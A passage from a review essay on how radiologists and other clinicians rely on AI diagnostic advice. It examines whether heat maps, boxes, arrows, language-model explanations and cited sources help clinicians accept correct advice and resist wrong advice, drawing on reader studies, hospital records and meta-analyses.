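
The second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, added arrows pointing to the abnormality on half of the images. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. This time all the advice was correct. The arrows significantly improved only the non-radiologists' accuracy, though radiologists seemed to benefit on the hardest case. On the other cases, radiologists were often right already, so they had little room to improve.

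The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. Arrows could have raised the score by helping physicians see the abnormality or by making them more likely to accept the advice.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice because, with only eight cases, a few errors might have convinced participants that the adviser was incompetent. Comparing the two experiments supports this concern. Physicians rated the quality of correct AI advice without arrows at 4.96 out of 7 in the experiment that included errors and 5.28 in the one that didn't. Ratings of the same kind of advice labelled as human were almost identical (5.28 and 5.26). Planted errors may therefore lower people's opinion of an AI's correct advice too, and an experiment with many of them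 could underestimate how much clinicians would rely on a more accurate product. But the two groups took part about two years apart, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

### A box on the image and a record in the file

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists were influenced by a box around the suspicious region and by knowing whether the AI's result would stay on file. Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The AI results were simulated. A member of the team labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal" and deliberately made 12 of the labels wrong, on 4 X-rays with cancer and 8 without.

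The first session had no AI. In two others, the radiologists saw only the AI's labels. The experimenter told them before one of these sessions that the AI's results would be kept, and before the other that the results would be deleted. In the last session, they were told that the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal". The table gives the error rates of the five radiologists in the analysis for only the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

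| | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless scans when the AI said "Abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

These radiologists hardly ever missed the four cancers when working alone, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI's label was wrong. The setup may have increased the pressure to agree with the AI, because the experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call and the radiologist answered aloud.

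Telling radiologists that the results would be deleted reduced needless scans from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). The fall in missed cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI if the disagreement will be recorded, since agreeing seems safer if a patient later sues. The participants knew they could not harm a patient or be sued, so the effect might be larger in a hospital. If this explanation is right, part of what looks like trust in a display would be caution about liability, which a better display would not remove.

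With the box, radiologists missed fewer cancers than with the label alone (20.7% compared with 33.0%, p = 0.04). But the software drew boxes only on X-rays it called abnormal, so none of the four cancers it wrongly called normal had a box that could have exposed the error. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved effort on the other images, which left the radiologists more attention for images without a box. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. The improvement also amounts to only two or three of the 20 readings per session (four cancers read by five radiologists).

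On the eight healthy X-rays, a radiologist could have looked inside the box and found nothing. Needless scans fell only from 86.0% to 80.5% with the box, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.19), yet the paper's summary lists fewer false alarms as one of the box's benefits.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that their results underestimate the harm in practice, because they planted errors on images that radiologists were likely to get right. The four cancers fit that description, but radiologists working alone already asked for a scan about half the time on the healthy X-rays, so a false "Abnormal" often confirmed a suspicion they had anyway.

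### Adoption and resistance side by side

Most of these experiments did not record the clinician's own answer for the same patient, so the two rates can't be calculated directly. For Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists, the error rates with and without AI give an upper limit on resistance. They read 97.3% of cases correctly alone and 67.0% correctly after wrong advice, so at most 69% (67.0 ÷ 97.3) of the correct answers stayed correct. The true figure is lower if some readings changed from wrong to right. Where a study reports neither rate, the table gives the nearest available figure.

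| Study and display | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan trial, score alone | Not reported; accuracy 75.9% with the standard AI | Not reported; accuracy 61.7% with the biased AI |
| Michigan trial, score and heat map | Not reported; accuracy 77.4% with the standard AI | Not reported; accuracy 63.9% with the biased AI |
| Experiment with 220 physicians, box | Not reported; accuracy 92.8% | Not reported; accuracy 23.6% |
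| Experiment with 220 physicians, typical example | Not reported; accuracy 85.3% | Not reported; accuracy 26.1% |
| Gaube (2021), text without marks | Not reported | Not reported; accuracy significantly lower than with correct advice |
| *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, AI advice with arrows | Not reported; accuracy 94.6% for radiologists, 86.8% for others | No wrong advice given |
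| Bernstein and colleagues, label kept, no box | Not reported; more accurate than without AI | At most 69% on cancers, 29% on healthy X-rays |
| Bernstein and colleagues, label deleted, no box | Not reported; more accurate than without AI | At most 75% on cancers, 40% on healthy X-rays |
| Bernstein and colleagues, label kept, with box | Not reported; more cancers found than with the label alone | At most 82% on cancers, 40% on healthy X-rays |

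Accuracy can't be compared between studies, because the cases differ in difficulty and the "wrong" rows don't mean the same thing. In the Michigan trial, a biased score could be right by chance, for instance when an 85-year-old patient did have pneumonia, whereas in the experiment with 220 physicians the advice counted as wrong was always incorrect.

In comparisons within studies, marks on the image fairly consistently improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI's advice is correct. No study shows convincingly that marks or heat maps help clinicians resist wrong advice, and none shows that they make clinicians less able to resist it.

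### Whether explanations let clinicians catch errors

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. In the Michigan trial it did, because it coloured areas outside the lungs, but clinicians still followed the score. In the experiment with 220 physicians, radiologists had prepared the explanations for both correct and wrong advice. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come with a plausible box, which probably gave the physicians much less evidence of the error.

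Results from other fields of medicine are similar. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an earlier study of software for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not prevent clinicians from being misled by intentionally poor recommendations. In the paper's own prescribing experiment, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI. Some doctors commented that the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense.

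The Michigan group's later experiment on hiding doubtful scores, published in 2025, confirmed that mostly wrong output harms physicians' diagnoses of breathing failure. It did not retest whether better explanations prevent that harm. Two reviews from 2026 cover other evidence, much of it from experiments without deliberate errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right on 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 5 of 13 studies found that explanations improved performance, 6 found no effect and 2 found that they worsened it.

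The second review also offers some support for the idea that explanations expose errors. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing an explanation of incorrect advice. Lower trust was appropriate, but it doesn't show that they rejected the advice.

Defenders of explanations can reply that researchers have mostly tested poor ones. Jabbour, who partly agrees, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey, and called for better tools. A heat map that highlights bone doesn't show a clinician that the AI is estimating the patient's age. A sentence such as "This score is high mainly because the patient appears to be over 80" might make that clear. But a developer who knew enough to write that sentence would already know about the bias and could remove it. Explanations are most needed for faults that nobody has found yet, and those explanations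 have to be generated automatically.

There is some evidence that the kind of explanation matters. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds in software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists reported that one kind helped them check individual tumours and so find local mistakes, but didn't let them judge the reasoning behind the overall stage. They most trusted a different kind, which resembled their own clinical reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* covers a 2026 experiment with language models in which step-by-step reasoning led to more appropriate reliance than a list of possible diagnoses did.

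Given these results, it is reasonable to expect some explanations to work better than a heat map, particularly if they point to something the clinician can check. But the results don't justify the heat maps and boxes now in use, because these kinds of explanation failed to protect clinicians from AI errors when researchers tested them.

Researchers can also falsify the explanation and leave the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. Doctors first chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw it with reasons that the researchers had scrambled, for instance by assigning one factor's importance to another. Experts checked that none of the scrambled reasons was plausible, and the doctors weren't told about the change. If doctors become just as confident with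 scrambled reasons as with genuine ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

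## Randomised experiments with written explanations from language models

A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any diagnosis, right or wrong. It can be instructed to write a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of candidates or a step-by-step argument that draws on the image, the patient's history and textbook knowledge. A clinician can read such an argument without training, but she may not know what the colours of a heat map mean.

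In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, an early test, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) showed three doctors a model's explanations of how patients' complaints fitted particular diagnoses. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often when they saw the explanations, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

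A language model generates each piece of text from the input and the text so far, so reasons written after a diagnosis can't have influenced it. Reasons written before the diagnosis can influence it, but the diagnosis may also depend on something they leave out. Like a heat map, a written rationale can make medical sense without showing what produced the answer.

Suppose a model receives the X-ray of the 60-year-old man with the hazy patch, along with a note that he has a cough. It might output "pneumonia" almost entirely because of the note, then add a sentence about a patch with a blurred edge. The radiologist sees the patch and concludes that the AI read the image the same way she did. But the answer came from a note she has also read, so it adds nothing to her evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites findings that models which take both images and text often answer from patterns in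 language and make little use of the image.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it mentions a small nodule that the radiologist missed, she can look for the nodule herself. If she finds it, the nodule is evidence whether or not it influenced the AI. But the rationale doesn't show how the AI reached its answer, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give that answer.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found no association between the confidence measured in the model's reasoning and the accuracy of its diagnoses. The researchers infer that showing physicians this reasoning is unlikely to improve their performance.

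### A short answer, a list or an argument

In the largest experiment on this question with radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in Munich randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

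| Group | Radiologists | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses, with reasons | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) |

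Only the radiologists with step-by-step explanations did significantly better than those without AI. They also scored 7.2 points higher than the group with short answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the group with lists (3.2 to 16.3). The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference between those two groups. Radiologists rated all three kinds of output as similarly helpful.

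The short answers averaged 63 words and often restated the case, while the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares little reasoning with a lot, and can't show the effect of giving a diagnosis alone.

The paper prints the outputs for one case, a 59-year-old woman with a mass in a blind eye and tumours in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step output named it in the first sentence and gave reasons afterwards, so those reasons could not have led the model to the diagnosis. The reasons repeated findings from the written case description, and one called the removal of the eye "pathological confirmation", although the description gave no laboratory result. A radiologist could check most of this text against the description without looking at the scan.

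### Results for correct and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's offer little support for this. The paper gives these figures separately for outputs with correct and incorrect explanations, and without margins of error. For two of the groups, one can work out the underlying counts from the group sizes and the AI's accuracy, and combine them. The intervals in the table are rough, and too narrow, because they treat all readings as independent.

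| Output shown | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 88.9% of 360 readings (85% to 92%) | 28.3% of 120 readings (21% to 37%) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 92.4% of 368 readings (89% to 95%) | 30.4% of 92 readings (22% to 40%) |
| List (first diagnosis) | 87.7% with a correct explanation, 75.0% with an incorrect one | 63.3% with a correct explanation, 80.0% with an incorrect one |

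Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with a short answer. The step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy came entirely from cases the AI got right. Correct diagnoses in those cases made up 73.9% of all readings in the step-by-step group and 66.7% in the short-answer group. The step-by-step group may have been slightly better at reaching the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, since it had four such cases instead of five and they added about as many points to its accuracy. This result is much weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

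LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, goes further and warns that brief answers can encourage misplaced trust. In the paper's figures, brief answers led to no more agreement with wrong advice than full arguments did.

The figures also don't suggest that radiologists relied on checking the reasons. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they matched it in 90.8% of readings if the explanation was also right and in 94.0% if it was not. Many may have known the diagnosis themselves. The experiment didn't record what each radiologist thought before seeing the output, so adoption and resistance can't be calculated.

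Better advice may also explain part of the step-by-step group's advantage. GPT-4 got one more case right when asked to explain step by step, a difference that could easily be chance. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still 1.66 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with short answers (1.10 to 2.49). The difference between formats was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, so the test had little power. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it drops the cases in which the format could matter most.

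### Why wrong lists misled radiologists

The lists produced the clearest sign of harm. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of readings, more than twice as often as with the other formats. This is surprising because doctors routinely write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete. For the woman with the eye tumour, the list contained metastatic carcinoma, three other diseases of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma, the correct diagnosis. A radiologist who considers only the listed diagnoses will choose a wrong one. A single wrong diagnosis doesn't give the impression of a complete list, and the radiologist may still think of alternatives. A prediction set that omits the true disease carries the same risk as the list.

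The wrong answers differed between groups, however. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with lists, five with short answers and four with step-by-step explanations. In three of the seven, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so the model may have put a close alternative first, a mistake clinicians would easily accept. A fairer test would present the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

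### Answers with cited sources

A model can cite published text to support its answer instead of writing an argument. Chanda and colleagues built such a system for the study of 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. For each dermatology question, the software searches a collection of clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages are sufficient, and if not, rewrites the search up to twice. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists those it used.

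The physicians saw the model's chosen option and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but no written argument. The researchers hid the sources' names so that a famous textbook's reputation would not influence the physicians. Before deciding whether to change an answer, each physician judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the model's choice.

| | At least one passage judged supportive (95% interval) | No passage judged supportive (95% interval) |
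|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121, or 76.9% (67.8% to 84.9%) | 17 of 50, or 34.0% (20.8% to 47.7%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23, or 34.8% (17.2% to 52.6%) | 23 of 25, or 92.0% (79.2% to 100%) |

Chanda and colleagues showed every physician the citations on every question, so the citations were not randomised. The table sorts the decisions into two columns afterwards by the physician's own judgement, which may itself reflect a leaning towards the model's answer. The questions in the two columns also differ. An experiment that randomised whether citations appeared could find much smaller effects.

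It made sense for physicians to check whether the passage supported the model's answer. In a set of 192 questions, each judged by three raters, the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the rest. Giving supported answers more weight will therefore usually help a physician, but it does harm in the few cases where a wrong answer comes with a convincing passage, such as one that describes the right disease but doesn't settle the question asked.

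### When convincing citations would pay

If the differences in the table were entirely due to the citations, the net-gain identity would show when convincing sources improve accuracy. They would raise adoption by 42.9 percentage points and lower resistance by 57.2. For accuracy to rise, the gain from the first must exceed the loss from the second:

**0.429 × P(AI right, physician wrong) > 0.572 × P(AI wrong, physician right)**

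Perceived support improves accuracy overall only if the cases in which the AI could correct the physician outnumber those in which it could mislead her by more than about 1.3 to 1. In this study there were 171 of the first and 48 of the second, or 3.6 to 1. Perceived support in every case, rather than in none, would correct about 73 more errors and lose about 27 more correct answers, a net gain of about 6 percentage points over the 736 decisions.

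A more accurate physician would gain less. If she and the AI are equally accurate, cases where only she is right are as common as cases where only the AI is right, and convincing citations would make her less accurate. The break-even ratio also holds only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If giving up a correct answer were twice as harmful as missing a correction, the ratio would have to exceed 2.7 to 1.

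The ratio of 1.3 is imprecise because few decisions involved wrong advice. A rough calculation that ignores repeated answers from the same physician gives a range of 0.8 to 2.3.

### Checkable content or a mark of authority

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when the results from Spitzer and colleagues' Munich study are split by whether the advice was right. Spitzer and colleagues report that richer explanations help physicians catch errors, while Chanda and colleagues find that apparent support makes errors harder to resist. But the step-by-step explanations in the Munich study didn't reduce agreement with wrong advice. In both studies, physicians with more apparent support accepted correct answers more often, although in Munich the difference from short answers could be due to chance.

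A step-by-step explanation makes claims about the patient, such as the presence of tumours in the liver, which a radiologist can compare with the case. A passage from a guideline describes a disease in general, so she can confirm that it supports what the model implies about the disease, but it doesn't show that this patient has it. The passage may therefore work mainly as a sign that the answer has some authoritative basis. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were randomly chosen, although the participants were not experts.

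The physicians resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when they saw no support, which suggests that visibly irrelevant sources can also expose an error. If so, how well citations protect a physician depends on how often the model's wrong answers come with obviously weak sources. About half of the wrong answers that could have misled these physicians did.

An explanation that makes claims about the patient can still lead readers to accept a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie reports that in the Seoul study of ten readers and 100 chest cases, better rationales were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed synovial sarcoma in a woman with a mass in her chest wall. Its rationale described the position and appearance of the mass well enough to score 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers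 accepted the diagnosis. The description could have been accurate but fitted the true diagnosis, a different tumour, equally well. Readers with more expertise accepted wrong suggestions less often. The study rated the quality of the rationales but did not randomise it, so the more tempting wrong diagnoses may also have been easier to write good rationales for.

Two experiments outside medicine varied whether people saw an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw answers with an explanation, with sources, with both or with neither. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, and raised participants' confidence in their own answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gave 240 people AI advice on whether used cars were overpriced. Unlike in the Munich study, the AI's answers were the same with and without explanations,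 and 75% were right. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In the same experiment, some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed, but participants followed the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree. Seeing the separate verdicts also reduced how often participants overruled wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

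Giving clinicians the evidence without a recommended answer may be safer. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist answered questions more accurately with the passages a model had retrieved than without them. But only one radiologist took part, and the gain was not statistically significant on a second set of questions.

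To separate the effect of checkable content from that of authority, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both correct and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only share their topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers, which suggests that people may notice a contradiction. However, a fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis may contain no inconsistency.

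## What clinical records, interviews and pooled reviews add

Clinicians in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answers, and they rarely use the AI for more than a few sessions. Hospital records can show how clinicians respond to AI over years of ordinary work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyses records of 117,063 CT scans that doctors at eight sites of an academic health system ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. A little under half of the scans date from before the health system installed an AI to detect embolisms.

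### Agreement with an embolism detector

The AI outputs yes or no, without a probability. If the output is yes, the software moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key slice overlaid with a heat map. If the output is no, the scan keeps its place in the queue and the software shows a grey indicator.

On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative outputs and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative outputs more readily, but a similar gap would appear even if the AI had no influence on them, because most patients have no embolism. Suppose one in ten patients has an embolism, and a radiologist and an AI read all the scans separately. Each finds 90% of the embolisms and wrongly reports an embolism in 1.5% of the other patients. If their mistakes are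 unrelated, the radiologist will agree with 98% of the AI's negative outputs and 78% of its positive ones without seeing any of them.

The records don't contain the radiologist's opinion before she saw the AI's answer, so they can't show how often radiologists adopted or resisted that answer. The alert nearly always arrived after she had opened the scan, and she may already have begun to form a view. High agreement between radiologists and the AI therefore doesn't conflict with the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave to an AI's probabilities.

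### Why radiologists rejected fewer alerts over time

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive outputs in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned which alerts to believe or begun to defer to the AI. In the invented example below, 88 of every 100 alerts are correct and 12 are false alarms.

| Per 100 alerts | First year | Later, if radiologists learned | Later, if they deferred |
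|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts rejected | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| False alarms rejected | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| All alerts rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms accepted | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 100 | 86 |

The hospital records show only the total number of rejected alerts, which falls from 30 to 12 in both cases. Deference even makes the radiologists more accurate in this example, but seven patients are diagnosed with a clot they don't have. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an independent diagnosis for both the accepted and the rejected alerts.

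Follow-up scans are the nearest substitute in the records. Among patients who had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected an alert, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism on that scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. The 31% is weak evidence that many rejections were mistakes, because the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients, their doctors had some reason to scan them again, and a new clot can form within a month.

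Other changes could also have lowered the rejection rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and liability. Some sites installed the AI after the first year, so the later averages cover a different group of hospitals. A shift towards emergency patients is a less likely explanation, because the rate fell similarly among emergency scans alone.

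Patient outcomes don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed embolism in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% afterwards, but the total could stay stable even if decisions about individual patients got better or worse. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but in their figures deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would explain. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, so the rise isn't good evidence against the AI.

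### One display for every radiologist

Every radiologist in these hospitals used the same basic display, so the records can't show what a probability, or an alert without a heat map, would have changed. The software was improved in some ways during the study, including closer integration with the queue and the image viewer, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not measure the effect of these improvements.

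They did record how often radiologists moved the cursor over the preview image, which the typical radiologist did for about a third of alerts. Agreement with positive outputs was highest, at 91%, in a group that viewed the image this way for 26% of alerts on average. It was about 81% both in the group that viewed it least (8%) and in the group that viewed it most (45%). The researchers suggest that the group that viewed it least bypassed the alerts and the group that viewed it most checked them critically. However, radiologists chose when to look at the image. Some may have looked more closely because they already doubted an alert, so the image need not have changed their minds.

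Although the radiologists shared the same display, some rejected half of the AI's positive outputs and others almost none. Part of this spread is chance, since the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven, and the AI flagged only about one scan in nine. But real differences between radiologists would also make it risky to compare displays at different hospitals.

A hospital group could learn more by changing the display at its sites on different dates, for example by adding a calibrated probability to the alert. Sites still using the old display would show which changes were happening for other reasons. The group would still need confirmed diagnoses to tell whether radiologists had got better at choosing which alerts to reject.

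### Complaints about broad heat maps

Interviews and small usability studies can reveal problems that hospital records don't capture. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to judge five heat maps from an AI that detects a group of muscle diseases on MRI scans. The AI classified about 95% of test images correctly, but five of the radiologists said they distrusted it, and the other two tended towards distrust.

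The seven radiologists called the heat maps "very broad and generic", and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Measurements support the complaint, as on average only 30% of the heat lay inside the diseased areas that a senior radiologist had outlined. When the seven marked the same images themselves, between 48% and 97% of what they marked lay inside those areas.

The maps may also have failed to show what the AI used. Blurring the most highlighted parts of the images changed the AI's output about as little, on average, as blurring the least highlighted parts. The radiologists therefore had good reason to distrust the maps, but the AI was accurate. A poor explanation might lead clinicians to discount a good diagnosis, but this study can't confirm that because it had no group without heat maps and did not measure whether the radiologists' diagnoses changed.

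### What eye residents asked for

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested two aids to help trainee doctors diagnose wet macular degeneration, an eye disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. One was a heat map trained to highlight where specialists look. The other was a draft list of findings that the trainees could edit.

| | Heat map, 10 residents | Draft text, 4 residents | Both, 8 residents |
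|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the aid | 92.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy with the aid | 88.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnoses per minute before | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Correct diagnoses per minute with the aid | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Correct diagnoses per minute rose significantly only with both aids together, and much of the time saved was in writing. Residents spent 2.4 seconds editing their comments instead of 7.2, but took longer to reach a diagnosis (13.3 seconds instead of 10.8). The session with the aids always followed the one without them, so practice may also have helped.

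Residents found the heat map too crowded. They asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest", each with the name of the suspected finding and a confidence figure, such as 0.82 for fluid in the retina. They wanted to look at the plain image first and then use the AI as a check. Some wanted a reason for each highlighted spot, because they could already see that it looked abnormal.

These are requests, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested a display that marks a few points and gives a confidence figure for each. The existing studies are also too small to show how residents handle the AI's mistakes. In the study of both aids, eight residents each read 15 eyes with the AI. If the draft text implied the wrong diagnosis for 9% of eyes, roughly the model's error rate on single images, the residents would have seen only about 11 wrong drafts in total.

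### Other clinicians' preferences

Pathologists have also reported that explanations raise their trust. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that Evans and colleagues (2022) showed pathology professionals maps of the image areas that had made an AI's prediction more or less confident. About 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. Six people took part in one part of the study and 25 in the other. Their answers don't show whether the maps would have helped them diagnose more patients correctly.

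In a survey of acute-care staff, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. One nurse reported trusting AI "50%" and still working through the reasoning independently. Clinicians in an HIV-care study, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, judged the AI by comparing it with their own reasoning and expected to build trust in it by gradually using it alongside their usual practice. They generally wanted to know why it had flagged a patient as high risk, though not all wanted explanations.

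It is sensible up to a point for clinicians to compare an AI's output with their own judgement, but this gives them a reason to discount the AI whenever the two differ, which is the only time it could correct them.

Clinicians may not use the explanations they ask for. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues in which physicians and pharmacists considered AI advice on cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they seemed long or redundant. Others misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In a second study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations.

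### Requests compared with test results

Researchers have tested displays that resemble some of these requests, though rarely the exact design that clinicians described.

| What clinicians asked for | Results from related tests |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the output | In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised trust but hardly changed accuracy. In the Michigan trial, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased AI. |
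| A few precise marks | Marks on brain scans helped readers accept correct advice about bleeding. No study has shown convincingly that marks help clinicians reject wrong advice. |
| A confidence figure for each finding | In the income experiment, lay people followed correct answers more often, but also followed more of the wrong answers that came with a high figure. |
| A first look without the AI | Chen and colleagues' radiologists were about as accurate either way on the same 50 prostate scans, but they also received feedback between the two readings. Li and colleagues plan a direct comparison. |

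The request for precise marks has the best support, at least for small abnormalities that a reader might overlook. Clinicians often ask for reasons too, but that request has weaker support. They may still value reasons for purposes that reader studies don't measure, such as justifying a decision to a patient, which the HIV clinicians mentioned.

### Reviews of trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 papers published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five studies and did not change in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. They did not combine the results into an average effect, and they rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or higher.

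Counting five positive results in ten gives equal weight to very unequal evidence. One study had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Two of the five positive results came from surveys, one of 295 physicians and one of 86 radiographers. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which tested arrows on chest X-rays with 223 participants, is among the three that found no effect on trust. But the arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy when the advice was correct, so a display can improve diagnoses without changing trust.

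Trust ratings also depend heavily on whether clinicians agree with the AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust in an output was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't. A display could therefore get high trust ratings simply because clinicians accept more of the AI's output, including wrong diagnoses.

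Ratings of usefulness have the same problem. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of treatment advice for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and felt more confident, when it explained which patient data had influenced its recommendation. Neither result shows whether they chose better treatments.

### Reviews of performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results on performance, rather than trust, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, so the review is better evidence about people in general than about clinicians.

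The review reports results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means people with AI did better than the comparison.

| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
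| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

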